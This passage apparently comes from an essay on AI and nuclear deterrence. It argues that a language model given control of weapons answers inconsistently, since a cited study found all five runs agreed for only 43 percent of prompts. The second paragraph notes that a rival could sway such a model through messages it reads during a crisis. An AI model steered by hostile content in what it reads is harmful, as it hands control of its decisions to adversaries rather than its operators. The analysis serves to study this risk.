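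A language model can also give different answers to the same question. When Jensen and colleagues asked each crisis question five times, with the options in random order, all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the prompts. A government that gave such a model control of its weapons would be running something like Schelling's lottery without choosing the odds. It could estimate the odds by running the model many times, but the estimate would apply only to that model with that prompt. To trust the threat, a rival would have to verify both the model and the prompt, and the government could change the prompt in seconds.

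The rival might also influence the model's answer through its own messages, if the model reads them during the crisis. It could not influence a fixed rule that responds only to explosions in this way. A language model's flexibility may therefore be a disadvantage for making threats, because a rival that thinks it can talk the machine out of fighting has less reason to yield.
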